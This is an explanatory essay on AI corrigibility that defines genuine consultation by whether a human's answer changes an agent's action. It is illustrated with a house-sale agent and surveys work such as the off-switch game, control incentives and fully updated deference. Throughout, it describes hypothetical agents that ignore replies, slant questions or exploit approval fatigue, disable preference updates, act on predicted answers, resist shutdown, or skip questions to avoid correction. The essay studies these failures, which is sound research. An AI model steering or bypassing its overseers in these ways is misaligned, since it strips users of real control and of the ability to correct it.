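# Defining genuine consultation by whether the human's answer makes a difference

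## Why an agent told to consult people may do so in name only

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, such as sending messages, running code or moving money. Developers often want an agent to consult people, which means pausing before certain steps to ask its user a question and waiting for the reply. The consultation is empty if the reply cannot affect what the agent does, or if the agent has arranged the reply in advance. This problem is part of the study of corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let people correct or stop it without manipulating them. One proposed test of genuine consultation is whether the agent would have acted differently if the person had answered differently.

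Suppose an agent is selling a house for its user and has two plans. Plan 1 is to sell to a developer at a high price, and plan 2 is to sell for less to the tenants who live there. The agent's instructions require it to ask the user which plan to choose before it signs anything. But its training rewarded high sale prices, and if it chose alone it would carry out plan 1. The user would rather the tenants stayed. V stands for what the user wants, Q for how the agent asks, H for the user's answer, A for the agent's action, and U for the user's utility, meaning how good the outcome is as the user judges it.

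### Why designers want the question asked

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the usual reason not to write values directly into an agent: it is very hard, and a mistake may do great damage. The same reason applies to a developer who wants to set a rule beforehand for weighing money against tenants. An agent that learns values as it develops, somewhat as children do, leaves its programmers room to give feedback and correct it. No developer foresaw this house or these tenants, so the agent has to ask somebody.

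A further reason concerns the agent's own errors. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes designers who think their agent is incomplete, may have made mistakes in building it, and consider it dangerous for the agent to do large or strange new things without asking first. Ideally the agent would see itself the same way and treat a very high score for some plan as a reason to check with someone. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an agent concludes that it should tile the universe with paperclips, asks whether people really want that, hears everyone scream and changes its strategy. Asking protects people in this example only because the agent then changes its strategy, and an agent that asked the same question but made the paperclips anyway would be no safer than one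 that never asked.

Agents already commonly ask users for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents designed to request it as they work, and users who approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention, a condition known as "approval fatigue". Consultation can therefore be in name only because of the human, too. The agent may be ready to obey any reply but no longer learn much about V from it.

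### Asking to find out and asking for its own sake

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish terminal value (wanting a thing for itself) from instrumental value (wanting it for what it leads to). In their example, people drink orange juice because they like the taste, and open the car door because they have to drive to the shop that sells the juice. An agent can value asking people in either way, and which way it does greatly affects how it uses the answer.

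Suppose first that the house-selling agent's only goal is to maximise U, which is 10 if it carries out the plan the user wants and 0 otherwise. Let p be its probability that the user wants plan 1. If it acts on its best guess, its expected U is 10 × max(p, 1 − p). If it asks, gets a truthful reply and follows it, its expected U is 10. The gain from asking is therefore 10 × min(p, 1 − p), which is 5 when both plans are equally likely, 1 when the agent is 90 per cent sure and 0.1 when it is 99 per cent sure. Asking and then ignoring the reply gains nothing at any value of p, so the agent has no incentive to consult in name only. But it also has little incentive to consult genuinely once it is fairly sure which plan the user wants.

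Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proved a general version of this. In their game a robot can take an action whose worth to the human, U_a, it does not know; it can switch itself off, for a utility of 0; or it can announce the action and wait while the human allows it or presses the off switch. A rational human allows the action exactly when U_a is at least 0. Waiting beats acting at once by the expected harm that the human would prevent, and beats switching off by the expected benefit that the human would let through. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two amounts:

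Δ = min{ E[U_a | U_a > 0] · Pr(U_a > 0), E[−U_a | U_a < 0] · Pr(U_a < 0) }

Δ, the robot's incentive to defer, is positive whenever the robot thinks the value of its action could be either positive or negative. If the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, Δ shrinks to zero as the curve narrows. An unreliable human weakens the incentive further. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any situation in which an agent may defer a decision to a human. Whether the agent should defer depends on how confident it is that it would decide correctly and how confident it is that the human would.

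An agent that learns its values can decline to ask a question even when there is no penalty for asking. In Stuart Armstrong's *Cake, or death!*, an agent is equally unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and its programmer will tell it which is right if asked. With a sensible learning rule, asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent asks. But if it works out that the programmer would answer "cake", asking is worth only 1, since it would then have to bake the cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong blames the learning rule, which changes the agent's credence only when it hears the answer, even if it already knows what the answer would be.

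A designer who sees the motive to ask fade like this will be tempted to reward asking directly. Nayebi (2025) does this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, where the agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms. The term with the largest weight is +1 if the agent waits for the human and −1 if it goes ahead or switches itself off. Other terms reward telling the truth and keeping the switch working. With suitable gaps between the weights, no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait, and Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in a one-step game waits whenever it can. The waiting term doesn't need to include the human's reply, because under the rules of the game the agent is off if the human chooses "off". The house sale has no such rule, so the agent still picks the plan after the user replies, and the reward for waiting is the same whichever one it picks.

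Training experiments give some evidence that a model rewarded for asking questions can keep asking them even when they are no longer useful. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained small language models to ask about ambiguous queries, with another model playing the user. They rewarded correct final answers, gave a bonus of 0.3 for asking when the query was ambiguous, and penalized asking when it was clear. A separate information reward measured how much the user's reply raised a fixed model's log-probability of the correct answer, compared with the same conversation without the reply. When they removed the information reward but kept the bonus, a 3-billion-parameter model asked about as often, but the quality of its answers after asking fell to nearly zero. In a 7-billion-parameter model the loss was much milder, from 0.768 to 0.700 on a measure of overlap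 with the correct answer, so the results give no evidence that the problem grows with model size.

Li and colleagues' models also wrote questions and then plausible answers to them without waiting for the user, which looks like an extreme form of empty consultation. Faulty questions of this and similar kinds became roughly twice as common when the researchers removed the bonus for asking, so the bonus does not seem to be the cause.

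Even if training firmly instills an urge to ask, the urge may not last. Yudkowsky and Soares describe curiosity as a rough stand-in for calculating the value of information, and expect that an agent that isn't attached to its curiosity may remove it once it can do the calculation explicitly. It seems an agent could remove an urge to consult for the same reason. It would then ask only when the information is worth the trouble. An agent that is attached to asking will protect that habit, but the attachment doesn't give it a reason to do as the user says.

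### The cheapest way to have consulted

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the house-selling agent scores 10 for plan 1 and 6 for plan 2, because of the price, and gets 5 more points if the record contains a question and a reply. It assigns equal probability to the two possible replies.

1. Carrying out plan 1 without asking scores 10.
2. Asking and following the reply scores 5 + (10 + 6)/2 = 13, so the bonus does get the agent to ask.
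3. Asking and then carrying out plan 1 whatever the reply scores 5 + 10 = 15.

A larger bonus doesn't help. With a bonus of 500, following the reply scores 508 and ignoring it scores 510. Both totals include the bonus, so whatever its size, the agent loses 2 points by following the reply. A weak agent might miss the third option or follow replies out of habit, but a strong optimiser, an agent that searches widely and well for whatever scores highest, will find it.

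So the designer adds a check: the agent gets the bonus only if its action matches the recorded reply. Ignoring the reply now scores 12.5 on average, less than the 13 for following it. But suppose a certain wording of the question gets the user to say "plan 1" nine times in ten. Asking in those words and then following the reply scores 5 + 9 + 0.6 = 14.6, and the record shows that the agent followed every reply. Yudkowsky (2016) states the general principle in *User maximization* that if the quantity an agent maximises includes an interaction with the user, the designer has told the agent to optimise the user.

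An agent can also steer the answer without changing how it words the question. In *cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, Armstrong lets an agent choose whom to ask, in a world with a hundred people who will say "Cake!" and one who will say "Death!", and gives it control over which sort of person makes up the next generation. His *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* adds selective questions, silence on key issues and, at the extreme, imitating humans to supply the wanted answers itself. The house-selling agent could use a more mundane method and make its question the fortieth approval request of the afternoon, when the person may no longer be reading them carefully.

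Asking people questions may also make them less watchful about what comes next. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants answered two clarifying questions before a language model gave its recommendation, while others got it straight away. Those who had answered questions more often accepted the recommendation unchanged, including its errors, though their general trust in the system was no different. The recommendations did respect their answers, and the errors broke some other requirement, so the consultation was not empty. The result suggests that asking a question can make people readier to accept a plan, besides getting information from them, and this is useful to an agent that wants its plan to go through.

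### Three ways out of listening

Yudkowsky and Soares had met the same difficulty years earlier in another form. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the same online supplement, they describe their earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on what they then called the shutdown problem. They were trying to describe an agent that follows instructions until someone presses a button, then shuts down cleanly, and never tries to influence whether the button is pressed. Adding code that swaps the agent's goals is not enough, because an agent still pursuing the old goal has a reason to delete the code. A combined goal, which scores one thing if nobody has pressed the button and another if somebody has, gives the agent a reason to bring about whichever case is easier to score well in. It could do this by frightening the user into pressing the button or by keeping the user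 away from it. Scaling the two scores to be equal works only until a setback makes one of them more attractive again.

They wish they had called it the preference-learning problem. The real question was how an agent could incorporate "one more yes-or-no answer" from humans into its preferences, and the button was only an example. They name three ways such an agent can escape.

Once it is able to, the agent may remove the mechanism that adjusts its preferences. In the house sale, the agent deletes or bypasses the step that reads the user's reply, so it still asks the question but the answer has no effect.

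An agent told to consult people can manipulate them, or its own sensors, so that it receives preferences that are easy to satisfy. For example, it can word its questions to elicit such preferences.

An agent can also compute where its preferences would end up after everything it expects to observe, adopt those preferences now, and ignore people who say they made a mistake in the learning process. Such an agent reads the user's old emails, concludes that the answer will be "plan 2" and sells to the tenants. It may be right about the answer, but if the user objects that it has misread the emails, the objection comes too late to matter. In a more extreme version in the Arbital entry, the agent takes the programmers apart to learn everything about them at the molecular level, updates fully on what it finds and proceeds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a similar possibility when discussing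 the off-switch game, where the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources, they write, might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide.

### Six agents and two answers

Six imagined agents cover these escapes and a few neighbouring cases. All of them ask the user which plan to choose.

- The follower carries out the plan that the answer names.
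- The ignorer carries out plan 1 whatever the answer is.
- The contrarian carries out the plan that the answer rejects.
- The steerer words its question so that the user says "plan 1", and then does what the answer says.
- The predictor works out from old emails what the user will answer, and acts on that prediction without regard to the answer itself.
- The trifler always carries out plan 1, but lets the answer decide whether it signs on Monday or on Friday.

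To compare them, we need to define "what the agent would have done if the answer had been different" precisely, and we can do this with a structural causal model. Such a model is a list of variables, each computed by a fixed function from its direct causes and some random noise. In the house sale, V comes from the user's background and Q from the agent's design. H comes from V, Q and noise such as the user's mood. A comes from the agent's policy, the rule that maps what it observes (the answer, the emails) to what it does. U comes from V and A.

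An intervention, written do(H=h), sets the answer to h. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) defines this as replacing the function that normally computes the variable with the constant h, leaving every other function unchanged, and recomputing everything downstream. In the paper's example, a lecturer puts a lecture online, and the model computes the resulting attendance and, from that, the test results. In the house sale, A_h is the action that results from do(H=h). V, Q and the emails keep their values because the answer is not among their causes.

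Observing a user's answer is different from setting it, as the predictor illustrates. Over a thousand sales, users who answer "plan 2" will mostly get plan 2 from the predictor, because what they want shapes both their emails and their answers. In a log, answers and actions would agree almost perfectly. But if someone set the answer by hand and left the emails as they were, the predictor's action would stay the same.

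Here are the results for the user who wants the tenants to stay. The last two columns show what happens without any intervention.

| Agent | A_1: answer set to "plan 1" | A_2: answer set to "plan 2" | Answer the user gives | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | "Plan 2" | Plan 2 |
| Ignorer | Plan 1 | Plan 1 | "Plan 2" | Plan 1 |
| Contrarian | Plan 2 | Plan 1 | "Plan 2" | Plan 1 |
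| Steerer | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | "Plan 1" | Plan 1 |
| Predictor | Plan 2 | Plan 2 | "Plan 2" | Plan 2 |
| Trifler | Plan 1, signed Monday | Plan 1, signed Friday | "Plan 2" | Plan 1, signed Friday |

The simplest counterfactual definition of genuine consultation uses only the columns for A_1 and A_2. An agent that asked a question and received the answer h has genuinely consulted the user if the user could have given some other answer h′ for which A_h′ ≠ A_h, with all the noise in the model held fixed. With only two possible answers, the condition is A_1 ≠ A_2. Carey and colleagues base their notion of a response incentive on the same kind of comparison. A variable has a response incentive when every optimal policy must react to changes in it.

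## Requiring the action to depend on the answer

Setting the answer by hand shows whether a particular agent's policy responds to it. Designers also need to know in advance whether an agent will keep responding to the answer as it gets better at pursuing its goal. Carey and colleagues work this out from a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes for the agent's decision and the utility it pursues.

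### The house sale as a diagram

In the diagram of the house sale, V (what the user wants) has arrows into the old emails, the answer H and the utility U. Q, the wording of the question, also has an arrow into H, and the action A has one into U. The emails, Q and H have arrows into A because the agent can see them when it decides. V has no arrow into A because the agent can't see the user's wishes directly.

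Every node except A comes with its own function, as in a structural causal model. The agent's policy supplies the missing one, and an optimal policy is one that makes expected utility as high as possible. The answer H has a response incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some answer h and some setting ε of the noise for which

A_h(ε) ≠ A(ε)

Here A(ε) is what the agent does when nobody intervenes, and A_h(ε) is what it does with the same noise after do(H=h).

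This definition is demanding because every optimal policy must respond to the answer. Whenever the agent is exactly indifferent between listening and not listening, at least one optimal policy ignores the answer, so there is no response incentive. The definition is also lax, because the answer only has to change the action under some setting of the noise. An agent that heeds the user under one rare setting, and otherwise always sells to the developer, still responds to H. To find out whether the answer mattered in this particular sale, we have to hold the noise at the value it actually had.

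### Reading the incentive off the graph

Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a response incentive on the answer exactly when three conditions hold.

1. A directed path leads from the answer to something the agent observes.
2. A directed path leads from the action to the utility.
3. That observation is d-connected to the utility, given the action and everything else the agent observes.

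Two variables are d-connected if information can travel between them along some path in the graph, whichever way the arrows point. They are d-separated if what is already known blocks every such path. There are three patterns to check along a path.

Knowing the middle variable blocks the path in both a chain, such as answer → voicemail → transcript, and a fork, such as H ← V → U. In the chain, an agent that has heard the voicemail learns nothing more about the answer from the transcript. In the fork, the answer, H, is informative about U only because both depend on V, so an agent that already knew V for certain would have no use for the answer.

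In a collider, such as V → H ← Q, the path is instead blocked until the agent learns the middle variable or something it affects. The agent learns nothing about the user's wishes from the wording of the question alone. But once it has heard "plan 1", the wording matters, because that answer is weaker evidence of the user's wishes if the question was leading than if it was neutral. An agent trying to maximise U therefore has a reason to discount answers it has slanted.

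The house sale meets all three conditions. The agent observes the answer, its action affects U, and the path H ← V → U is open because the agent doesn't know V. Suppose instead that training leaves the agent with the sale price as its only utility. The price depends on the plan and not on what the user wants, so every path from the answer to the price runs through the action, which blocks it. The third condition fails, and some optimal policy ignores the answer. A bonus for asking doesn't change this, because it is the same whatever the user replies. A bonus for matching the action to the reply adds an arrow from H to the agent's score, so the third condition holds again.

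*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a later version of this work, gives a quicker procedure. We first delete every arrow into the decision from an observation that is useless given the others, then check whether a directed path still leads from the variable to the decision. If no path remains, no model with the original graph has a response incentive on the variable. If one does, at least one model with that graph has such an incentive. The graph alone can therefore rule out a response incentive, but we also need the model's numbers to establish one.

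### Wanting to know the answer and having to act on it

A variable has value of information, an older notion, if an agent can achieve higher expected utility by seeing the variable before deciding than by deciding without it. Everitt and colleagues show how this differs from a response incentive with the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school. In this imagined population, race affects grades only by affecting which school people attend. Once the predictor has the school as an input, race has no further value of information. Yet every optimal prediction responds to race, since changing an applicant's race would change the school and so the prediction. If the university hides the school from the predictor, race gains value of information and loses its response incentive.

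The same can happen with consultation. If the agent never asks a user who may know which plan is best, the user's answer would have value of information but no response incentive, because it never reaches the agent. If the answer does reach the agent, and only by one route, the two notions agree. Every optimal policy responds to the answer when hearing it can raise the agent's expected utility, and some optimal policy does not when hearing it can't. So for an agent that maximises U, requiring the action to depend on the answer amounts to requiring that hearing the answer can still raise the agent's expected utility.

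### An answer that comes too late to matter

Suppose the agent maximises U, which is 10 for the plan the user wants and 0 for the other. The old emails make it 95 per cent sure that the user wants plan 1. People also misread questions and click the wrong button, so the agent reckons that an answer is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever plan the user wants. It asks, and the user says "plan 2". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user wants plan 1 is now

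(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.68

The agent has taken the answer seriously, and its confidence has dropped a lot. But plan 1 is still the better bet, so the agent sells to the developer. It would have done so after either answer, which means its consultation fails the counterfactual test even though it was trying to please the user.

If the emails had made the agent only 80 per cent sure, the same calculation would give 0.31 and it would sell to the tenants. Asking would raise its expected utility from 8 to 9. At 95 per cent, asking does not raise expected utility, and a rule that forced the agent to follow the answer would lower it from 9.5 to 9. The threshold is 90 per cent, where the emails are as reliable as the answer and the agent is indifferent after hearing "plan 2". The diagram has the same arrows in all these cases.

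A larger penalty for a wrong choice can make the agent's action depend on the answer again. Suppose that selling to the developer against the user's wishes scores −20 instead of 0. If the user answers "plan 2", an agent that started at 95 per cent expects about 0.4 from plan 1 and 3.2 from plan 2, so it follows the answer. An agent that started at 97 per cent would still override it. For any finite penalty, there is a level of confidence beyond which the user's answer, if it is at all unreliable, no longer changes what the agent does.

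### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, try to keep the agent uncertain about what a human wants. The agent aims to maximise the human's utility, and treats what the human does as evidence of what that utility is. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a babysitting robot that normally takes the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday, the park is on fire, and the mother is barricading the door and screaming. A robot with a fixed instruction would go anyway, while a robot playing an assistance game would conclude that she doesn't want the children to go.

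The off-switch game is a small assistance game, and the main result about it is that a robot unsure whether its action is good will wait for a rational human's verdict. The proof assumes that the verdict depends on how good the action is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot instead models the human as an ordinary part of the environment that lets the action through with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p times the expected value of acting. This is never more than the robot could get by choosing the better of acting and switching off.

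For a human who makes some mistakes, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the incentive to wait:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

The function π(U_a) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U_a, and π′ is its slope. The first term is therefore large when the robot is uncertain and the human sharply distinguishes good actions from bad ones. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is the loss the robot would expect if C happened at random. As σ² shrinks to zero, only the second term remains, so a robot that is certain of the human's utility defers only to a human who never makes a mistake.

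A designer could respond by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy observation of a customer's preferences. The robot waited more readily but became less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Too little uncertainty is also a hazard. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who sends the robot a message about their preferences. The robot uses the message to estimate the human's utilities, then acts, does nothing or defers. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore warns against building such systems on machine learning models that do not account for uncertainty.

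*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how small the incentive to ask can be, with an example adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with all values equally likely, then booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks but gains only half a point by doing so.

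Neth points out that Rob may mishear the reply. Suppose it mistakes a "yes" for a "no", or the reverse, with probability e. Asking and then doing as it heard is now worth 40.5 − 41e, which is less than 40 once e is above about 1.2 per cent. Rob would then rather not ask in the off-switch game, where the robot must abide by the verdict. If Rob has the same beliefs and must ask, but is free to decide after hearing the reply, it will book the hotel whatever it hears, which makes the consultation empty.

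Neth also questions whether an agent would always want to learn. The theorem behind the off-switch result covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down free information because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so real agents can at best approximate it. An agent that knows its updating is imperfect will sometimes expect to do better by not hearing the answer.

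### Fully updated deference

Even if all of this works as intended, the uncertainty is temporary. Suppose an agent is 80 per cent sure that the user wants plan 1, then finds an email that is about five times as likely if that is true. The agent will now be 95 per cent sure, and the user's answer of "plan 2" no longer changes what it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned all it can about human values, from any source, it has no more reason to defer. It can also foresee this, which gives it a reason to refuse to be switched off in the meantime.

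Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The humans argue that it should let them switch it off, since they know more about their favourite colour than it does. It asks what the colour is, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI wanted only one fact from the humans, but it would pass a test of counterfactual dependence, because it would have made blue paperclips if they had said blue.

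According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent in the off-switch game defers to the human only if its uncertainty is well calibrated, it regards human interventions as informative, and it cannot get the same information elsewhere. An agent that keeps gathering evidence will eventually violate the last condition.

One reply is that if the agent is right that people would be better off if it carried on, stopping it would be a mistake. If it is wrong, the real problem is its faulty prior beliefs about human values, which any advocate of assistance games already accepts must be solved. But the agent may be unable to discover the fault. Suppose that emails of the kind the house-selling agent relies on are right only 70 per cent of the time, not the 95 per cent it assumes. After the answer "plan 2", the correct probability for plan 1 would be 0.21, but the agent arrives at 0.68. If the user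 protests, the agent interprets the protest by the same faulty rule. People wanted the agent to be correctable in case it had faults like this one.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, argues that an agent with a sensible prior keeps observing, asks permission and chooses cautious actions while it can still learn more. It could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. Even then, he adds, an agent maximising something 0.1 per cent off would probably serve people far better than their own efforts. Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects further evidence to settle its remaining doubts, which may be long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people can currently write down would, at that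 point, end up far from real human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, their central disagreement is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that the objection holds in the limit, since uncertainty does not remove the need to find a learning rule that gives the right result once the evidence is in. But he allows that one could remain hopeful if the limit is far away, or if progress on understanding human values keeps pace with progress in AI. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, agrees that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is something left to learn. He nevertheless does not find fully updated deference very compelling, and rejects utility uncertainty as a solution for superintelligent AI on other grounds. A blunter reply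 is that no rational agent could satisfy the objection, because it would have to let people correct it forever without ever drawing a conclusion from what they have told it.

Whether the objection correctly predicts a catastrophe depends on how wrong the agent's values are. But it applies to consultation even if the agent is perfectly calibrated and well-meaning, because such an agent still stops depending on the human's answer once its other evidence is better. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a shutdown button should work even if the designers have made serious errors in the agent's prior or reward, and therefore proposes a small, separately verified module that can override the agent's actions. Similarly, a rule that the agent must abide by the user's answer would make its action depend on that answer however confident the agent was.

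### Acting on a predicted answer

The predictor, which infers the user's answer from old emails and acts on it, is what a fully updated agent might look like. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell remarks that a robot in the off-switch game is indifferent between asking and going ahead if it is already certain what the human will decide. This indifference is enough to remove the response incentive, since one of the robot's optimal policies doesn't use the answer.

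A perfect predictor arguably still consults the user. The user gets the plan they would have named, and if they had wanted something else, the emails would have been different and so would the sale. In the causal model, do(V = plan 1) changes what the predictor does while do(H = "plan 1") does not, so the predictor's action depends on what the user wants but not on what the user says. Aiming at predicted responses can even be safer than aiming at actual ones. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which gives it an incentive to make users' opinions more extreme and their clicks more predictable. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's mind would not increase its reward. An agent rewarded for satisfying predicted answers would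 likewise have no incentive to slant its questions.

But the user of a predictor can't change anything by speaking. Suppose the user met the tenants this morning and changed their mind. Their answer would reflect this. So would a perfect prediction, but an agent that works from archived emails will miss it. Even if the agent is right 99 times in 100, it will go wrong when the user has something new to say, which is when the question matters. It seems best to say that the predictor may serve the user's wishes very well but doesn't consult the user, even when it asks a question as a courtesy, as it does in the house sale.

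### Games in which the agent chooses whether to ask

Recent models let the agent choose between acting alone and asking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an assistance game in which the human's message contains both their preferences and any order to shut down. The robot also has an explicit option to defer, which standard treatments of the shutdown problem leave out.

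Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, put a small control layer around a trained agent that no longer changes. At each step the agent proposes an action, and the layer either plays, which carries out the action, or asks. At the same time, the human chooses to trust or to oversee. The human's choice affects what happens only if the layer asks and the human oversees. An oversight procedure can then replace the action or shut the system down. An agent inside this layer can't ask, hear an objection and proceed anyway, because it no longer controls the action after the question is asked, but it can still avoid correction by not asking.

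Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards, whenever the layer gains by switching from asking to acting, the human is no worse off. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both players the same reward, and the result then follows almost at once. In a test on a grid, they placed lava on the route that an agent had learned. The penalty was 50 points for each unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The overseer had no information about the goal and could only substitute a random safe move. Unsafe steps fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the players learned to intervene 28 per cent of the time, down from about half. Overman and Bayati then trained two 30-billion-parameter language models on 144 tool-use scenarios, one as the agent and one as the human, and these also learned to coordinate at risky steps.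 We can learn little from the experiments about an agent with a goal of its own, such as a high sale price, because the two players shared a reward, except in a variant of the grid test that gave them different penalties, and no real person took part.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies an agent with information the human lacks. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grasp, and its sensors show that the shelf bracket is giving way. The grasp is worth −840 to the operator if the bracket is bad and +430 if it is sound. The operator can't see the sensor data and puts the chance of a bad bracket at 30 per cent. She therefore values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead. Asking her lowers the payoff by 100. If she treats the question as routine, she will still approve the grasp, so the robot skips the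 question to avoid that loss and brings down the stack.

The outcome changes if both of them understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer the hazard from the question, and she halts the grasp. This arrangement is worth 96 points more than never asking, averaged over good and bad brackets, even though the robot is only half sure that she is the kind of operator who would mind. Tong recommends interfaces that make questions credible, or rare enough to be informative. If an agent instead sends forty approval requests in an afternoon, the person cannot tell which ones deserve a considered answer, even if the agent's policy would respond to any answer.

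### What the six agents do under the test

Of the six agents in the house sale, the follower passes the test of dependence, and the ignorer and the predictor fail it. The designers hoped to catch agents like the ignorer. Whether the predictor should fail is more debatable, but it does because the test considers what the user says, not what the user wants.

The contrarian also passes, because the definition only requires the actions to differ. An agent that wanted to minimize U would have the same diagram as one that wanted to maximize it, and its response incentive could be just as strong. A designer could exclude the contrarian by requiring A_h to be the plan that h names, which is a form of obedience. This requirement is easy to write down for two labelled plans, but much harder if the user may give an answer like "be fair to the tenants".

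The trifler passes because signing on Friday is a different action from signing on Monday. The AI that let people choose the colour of its paperclips passes in the same way. The designer could make the trifler fail by counting only the choice of plan as the action, but somebody would have to decide beforehand which differences are important. Part of the reason for having the agent ask was that nobody could foresee every choice it would face.

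The steerer is the hardest to detect this way because, once the answer is in, its policy is identical to the follower's. It differs from the follower in how it worded the question, and do(H=h) cuts the arrow from Q to H along with every other influence on the answer. The response-incentive criterion covers a single decision and takes Q as given. To detect the steerer, a definition has to account for where the answer came from, particularly whether the agent stands to gain by influencing it, which Carey and colleagues call a control incentive.

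## Requiring the answer to be the human's own

To detect an agent that steers the human's answer, H, we have to treat the wording of its question, Q, as one of the agent's decisions and ask what the agent gains through that wording's effect on H.

### What the agent gains through the answer

With the earlier scores (10 for plan 1, 6 for plan 2 and 5 more for matching the reply), the steerer expects 14.6 from its slanted wording, which gets the user to say "plan 1" nine times in ten. A neutral wording gets that answer half the time. If the agent still asks the slanted question but the user gives the answer they would have given to the neutral one, the agent's expected score falls to 13. The slanted wording adds nothing to the score directly, so the whole gain of 1.6 comes from its effect on the answer.

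This comparison is a nested counterfactual, in which one hypothetical change supplies the value for another. Let R be the reward the agent pursues, which may differ from the user's utility U. Let H_q be the answer the user would have given to wording q, and R_{H_q} the reward that follows if only the answer changes to H_q while the question stays as it was. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive, which in this case exists if under every optimal policy there is a wording q for which

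E[R_{H_q}] ≠ E[R]

Both expectations are conditional on what the agent knows when it chooses its words. The definition covers one decision at a time, so we hold fixed the rule the agent will later use to act on the reply.

The graphical criterion is simpler than the one for response incentives. A diagram allows a control incentive on the answer exactly when a directed path leads from the question through the answer to the reward. For the steerer this path is Q → H → A → R. The ignorer and the predictor don't use the answer, so their diagrams have no arrow from H to A, and slanting the question gains them nothing. They pass this test but fail the test of dependence, so a definition of consultation needs both conditions.

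Forbidding every control incentive on the answer would be a mistake, though. Suppose an agent maximises U, which is 10 for the plan the user wants and 0 for the other, and has no idea which plan the user wants. If it asks clearly, the answer is right 90 per cent of the time and the agent's expected U is 9. If it asks in confusing legal terms, the answer is no better than a coin toss and its expected U is 5. The agent therefore has a control incentive on the answer, which leads it to ask clearly. Its diagram has the same path as the steerer's, with U in place of R.

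Even without a control incentive, an agent may influence the human's answer. Everitt and colleagues point out that their definition leaves out side effects, where every optimal policy may push a variable in the same direction even though the agent gains nothing by it. For example, an agent with no interest in what users answer may keep its messages short to save time and so not mention the tenants, and most users will then say "plan 1".

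### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in an agent that pursues its goal while still learning what that goal should be. If the agent learns the goal by asking people, it can optimise their answers.

Let L be the goal the agent ends up with, and let w be a complete description of the world, including how each person would reply to each question. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule assigns goals to worlds in such a way that

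P(L | q, h) = Σ_w P(L | w) · P(w | q, h)

The right-hand side means that the facts alone determine the right goal, and that the question and answer only help the agent work out which world it is in. A learning process is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | q) · P(L | q, h)

has the same value for every way of asking q. The agent may learn a great deal from the answer, but it can't expect to push the result in a direction of its choosing. (Armstrong and colleagues state this for the average of the possible reward functions. With two possible goals it comes to the same thing.) Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

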